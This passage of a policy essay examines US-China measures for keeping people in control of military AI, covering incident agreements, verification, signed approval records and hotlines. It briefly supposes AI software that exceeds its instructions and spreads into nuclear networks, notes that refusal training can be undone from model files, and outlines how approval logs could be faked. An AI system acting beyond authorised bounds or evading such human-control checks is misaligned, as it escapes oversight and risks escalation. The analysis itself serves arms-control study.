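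The agreement could also fail because a navy doesn't want to avoid incidents. In 1998 and 2014, the United States and China signed accords on encounters at sea and in the air, but dangerous encounters continued. Soviet and American captains mostly wanted to watch each other without colliding, but China objects to American patrols near its coast, so it may want them to feel risky. CNAS still finds some interest in the Chinese military, citing a 2020 article in which Senior Colonel Zhou Bo used the 1972 agreement as a model for measures that would cover military AI. Rules can also limit a clash they fail to prevent. When Indian and Chinese troops fought on their disputed border in 2020, both sides generally kept to earlier agreements not to use firearms, which probably saved lives.

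Two simpler measures could accompany such an agreement. Navies could mark autonomous drones with lights, paint or radio signals, so that nobody assumes a person is steering. But a navy could mark a remotely piloted boat as autonomous to make others keep clear, and CNAS warns that a signal that people trust but misunderstand may be worse than none. States could also keep autonomous systems out of agreed areas. This would help most in areas that two countries both claim, but either government may fear that withdrawing its drones would weaken its claim.

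### The Brookings-Tsinghua papers

In September 2026, shortly before Trump and Xi met in Washington, Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* presented an American set of proposals by Melanie Sisson of Brookings and a Chinese set by Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University. Both had taken part in the unofficial dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. The Straits Times reports that neither government has publicly endorsed their ideas.

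Sisson proposes that only people should have the authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command, control and communications or strategically important infrastructure. A program that malfunctions, exceeds its instructions or falls under an intruder's control could break into a nuclear network without any order. The victim might have only minutes to decide whether the breach was the start of a war. If both governments had committed to this rule, and each believed the other, the victim would have more reason to suspect an accident.

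A promise to follow Sisson's rule would be hard to keep if the software were unreliable. Suppose an officer approves an operation against a port, and the program spreads through a shared network to a missile base. Nobody decided to attack the base, even though a person started the operation. A stricter rule would require the program to stay within the network the officer approved. Sisson's rule would also allow a person to order an attack on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which the victim would have even more reason to fear.

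Jiang wants explicit red lines against AI deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons and against autonomous attacks on nuclear command systems, as well as protections for infrastructure such as energy, finance and healthcare. The first red line repeats what Biden and Xi said in Lima, and the second, which is close to Sisson's proposal, would extend it to cyber operations. This overlap between an American and a Chinese expert is encouraging, but less so because they took part in the same dialogue.

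Jiang also asks for a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries can't use the same words to justify different levels of autonomy. An American officer may take the phrase to mean that a person approves each attack, when the Chinese speaker means only that somebody can stop the weapon. Brookings' *glossary of artificial intelligence terms* came out of an earlier attempt to solve this problem. The two teams in the dialogue set out to write parallel lists of definitions, which help each side understand the other's terms without requiring either to change its own.

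A shared definition of control would be more difficult because it would have to exclude something. If control meant that a person could stop an attack at any moment, the definition would rule out the terminal guidance that Russian and Ukrainian drones use once jamming cuts the link. Neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to give up such a useful technique. They could perhaps agree on a narrower definition that covers only nuclear systems, or on several named levels of control, and then state which level applies to each promise.

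### Keeping launch systems apart from AI networks

A state could also separate its nuclear launch systems from the networks that run its AI. Launch orders would travel through dedicated computers and cables, and those computers would accept no software from the conventional forces. This would address the fear that a fault or an intruder in a rival's battle-management software could reach the rival's missiles.

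Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, applies similar reasoning to AI-run forces in general, using nuclear command as a model. He recommends limiting how much of a force any one compromised part of a command network can reach, so that a single hack or faulty system can't compromise the whole force. He argues that commanders have good reason to accept such limits because the limits protect their own control.

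A government that sees its own benefit in separating its launch systems from other command systems could do so without waiting for a rival to do the same. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, make this point about the Lima statement, arguing that each country wanted to keep people in control for its own reasons and that the two governments negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. But the American plan to connect command systems includes nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), so the Pentagon also sees advantages in connection.

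Separating the launch systems does nothing about bad warnings. It is also hard to prove to a rival, because a wiring diagram that showed the separation would also show an attacker which cables to cut. CNAS discusses keeping crews aboard any bomber, fighter or submarine that carries nuclear weapons, a cruder measure that outsiders could partly see. Someone aboard could then refuse to launch, though the presence of a cockpit doesn't show who can authorize a launch.

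### Why human control is hard to verify

Most of states' experience with verification comes from nuclear arms control. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts more than 50 years of international monitoring and over a dozen agreements that required it. Outside nuclear weapons, it finds only two major agreements since 1945 with verification requirements, one on chemical weapons and one on conventional forces in Europe, which states have abandoned.

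Nuclear inspectors usually have something physical to count or measure. Fujimoto and Benz give the example of the SS-20 and SS-25 missiles, which looked identical from outside. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the SS-20 but not the SS-25. Experts could tell them apart with a neutron detector because the two carried different arrangements of warheads.

Whether a drone waits for approval may depend on a single setting, so an inspector who watches it wait learns little about what it will do later. Reading the software would help verify the approval step, which may be fairly simple code. But the part that recognizes a tank is usually a trained model, and Fujimoto and Benz say that methods for interpreting such models are not mature enough to give evidence that experts would generally accept.

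Patell and Guest divide verification into two claims. A state has to show that the systems its rival knows about behave as promised, and that it has no others. The second is harder to show because it might require access to every place where the state could hide a system. Evidence for the first can also go out of date quickly. Anyone who holds a model's underlying files can easily undo the training that makes it refuse certain requests, so a rival would need evidence that nobody had changed the model since the inspection.

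*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, argues that states so seldom limit their weapons mainly because inspections also reveal secrets. An agreement needs enough transparency to expose cheating, but the same transparency can help the other side plan an attack. If exposing cheating requires more openness than a state can safely allow, the two sides will not reach an agreement, even if both would be better off with one. One of the paper's cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, where inspections that might have shown that the government was not hiding banned weapons could also help its enemies attack it.

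Software probably makes this trade-off worse. Counting missiles doesn't show an inspector how to make one miss, but studying a targeting program could reveal what its sensors can detect and which disguises fool it.

Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, accepts that AI creates new obstacles to agreements on nuclear risk but thinks people often overstate them. AI changes quickly, but militaries absorb it slowly, so an agreement need not be out of date within months. Because the technology has commercial origins, many standards and testing practices are already partly public, and governments could refer to these in an agreement more easily than to classified programmes. These standards would help governments agree on how to test a weapon, but not on how to show that a person approved an attack.

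### Making restraint believable

Patell and Guest wrote about very powerful AI, but some of their ideas for showing restraint also apply to drones. They distinguish costs that a state bears only if it breaks its promise from costs that it bears either way.

Even a gesture of goodwill that requires a large sacrifice proves little when a state that plans to cheat would willingly make it too. In the earlier payoff example, with no loss from accidents, a state whose rival holds back gets 5 by delegating and 4 by holding back. If it first gives up 3 as a gesture of goodwill, it gets 2 by delegating and 1 by holding back, so it still delegates. If it instead loses 3 only when it delegates, it gets 2 by delegating and 4 by holding back, so it keeps its promise.

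Fear for its reputation may not be enough to make a government keep its word, so Patell and Guest consider an escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable and keeps it if the government breaks its promise. For example, a country could place AI chips in a foreign data centre and use them remotely, while the host could still seize or destroy them. They also describe a mechanism that would automatically lock a country's weapons or AI systems if it detected that the country had launched a first strike. They give the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran as a partial precedent, because it let sanctions return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. However, an enemy could disable the country's defences by faking evidence of a first strike. Patell and Guest also think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such arrangements today.

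Another of their ideas is an "active shield", a weapon that can fire only in response to an attack. A rival would have to believe that the restriction was real and covered most of the arsenal. The software would also have to judge correctly who attacked first, even though both sides would have reasons to deceive it. A restriction on location is much simpler, because the weapon only has to determine its position. A drone that cannot arm its warhead outside an agreed area would fit well into an agreement on autonomous incidents, though an enemy could still mislead it with false navigation signals.

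One of the easier proposals is to update the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. Even this could backfire, because a rival might speed up its own work if it took the new text as a sign that the United States had learned of a new AI capability.

### How a navy could show that people approve its attacks

Suppose a navy has armed drone boats and wants to convince a rival that a person approves every attack. It might do the following with current technology.

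1. Each officer carries a personal electronic key. To approve an attack, the officer uses the key to sign a message that names one weapon, one target and a time at which the approval expires.
2. A lock in the launcher stays closed until it receives a valid signature. The United States already has locks on nuclear weapons that prevent anyone from firing them without authorization.
3. The boat records what the officer saw, when the target appeared on the screen, when the officer signed and when the weapon fired.
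4. Every day the navy computes a short code from the day's records and sends it to the rival. The code reveals practically nothing about the records, but it would no longer match if anyone altered them.
5. Six months later the rival picks some of the records at random. The navy opens them, hiding details of its sensors, and the rival compares them with the attacks it observed itself.

The delay protects current operations, and opening only a random sample keeps most of the records secret. If the navy made 200 attacks and 10 of them lacked a valid approval, a rival that opened 20 records would have about a 66 percent chance of finding at least one of the 10. Opening 40 would raise the chance to about 90 percent. In the earlier model of repeated dealings, a six-month delay is also well short of what would undermine restraint, at least between patient states.

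A navy that meant to cheat would make its records look right. It could leave the officers' keys plugged in and let software do the signing, because a signature proves only that a key was present. A fingerprint reader would make this harder, but the navy controls both the reader and the officers. It could also keep a few undeclared boats without locks, or obey every rule in peacetime and load different software on the first day of a war. The rival might eventually find attacks that did not match any record, but only if it saw them and could tell which boat was responsible.

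Honest records would not prove much about an officer's judgment either. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a congressional human rights commission in September 2026 that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control", according to Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). The recorded times would expose an officer who approved each target in two seconds, but software with access to the key could wait 20 seconds before approving. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, urged lawmakers at the same hearing to ask whether anyone can audit a system's decisions afterwards. He said it can be hard to reconstruct how more complex systems arrived at a recommendation. The rival might therefore learn that an officer accepted the software's advice, but not whether the advice was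 good.

Results from exercises with false targets would be better evidence of officers' judgment, but a navy would be reluctant to tell a rival how often its officers fail to spot the false targets. This is the same trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe.

Imperfect evidence can still change a decision. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the navy lets its boats attack without approval. An honest navy passes the inspection 95 percent of the time, because it occasionally loses records, and a careless cheat passes 34 percent of the time. If the navy passes, the rival's estimate falls to about 19 percent. In the earlier example with an accident cost of 1.2, a state leaves its own decisions to people only if that estimate is below 20 percent, so a pass would be just enough to keep the rival from delegating. If a more skilful cheat could pass 80 percent of the time, the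 estimate would fall only to about 36 percent, and the rival would delegate too.

### Hotlines that go unanswered

Jiang proposes a dedicated US-Chinese military hotline for AI incidents, for cases where a government has minutes to decide whether an attack has begun and can't wait six months for a navy to open its records. In his hypothetical scenario, one country's defensive software responds automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country mistakes the response for an attack and retaliates. Over the hotline, the first government could explain that the operation was accidental, unauthorized or still under investigation. The official incident channel that Trump and Xi announced in September could do some of this if the armed forces used it.

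A government that uses a hotline to say an attack was an accident could be lying, since it would want its rival to believe this even if it had ordered the attack. It may also not know what happened, because it can take days to find out why software misbehaved.

Critics more often object that China might not answer. Chinese officials refused American calls about the Chinese balloon that crossed the United States in February 2023. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted by The Straits Times, says nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leaders have settled on a response, which "may take days if not longer". Beijing has also cut off military contacts to show displeasure. In August 2022, after the American politician Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, it cancelled several kinds of military talks, including those under the 1998 maritime agreement. The two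 countries did not agree to resume them until November 2023.

At least once, though, a call got through at a time of tension. In October 2020, American intelligence suggested that China feared an attack. General Mark Milley, then the highest-ranking American officer, called his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, and told him that the United States was not going to attack. Li took that call and another in January 2021. Milley was offering reassurance, whereas in 2023 Washington wanted an explanation. That difference may be why Li took the calls, since an officer can listen to a reassurance without first asking his leaders what to say, but two cases can't prove it.

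If so, a hotline would work best when the country whose software has misfired makes the call. It would then be more promising for American accidents than for Chinese ones, because a Chinese duty officer would need permission to call Washington. The two governments could reduce the delay by agreeing in advance on a few standard messages, based on Jiang's three explanations, that duty officers are allowed to send at once. Leaders who are used to controlling every contact may dislike this, but it would commit them to very little, especially if the first message said only that an investigation was under way.

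Regular meetings would probably help too, as they did under the 1972 agreement, if the right people attend. At the Geneva talks on AI in May 2024, the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into politics and trade. MacCarthy and Schonander want both countries to send senior officials and technical experts. The delegations would exchange methods for testing AI and reducing its risks, without bargaining over concessions, and would not discuss red lines until the two sides trust each other more. The proposal excludes even a crisis mechanism from the next phase of talks, which seems too cautious if an accident could happen before that trust exists.

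A hotline is too slow to interrupt two programs that attack each other within seconds, even if someone answers immediately. It can only help people decide what to do next, so they would have to make sure there is time for a call. For example, they could program automatic defences to block an intrusion but leave any counterattack to a person, who could use the hotline first.
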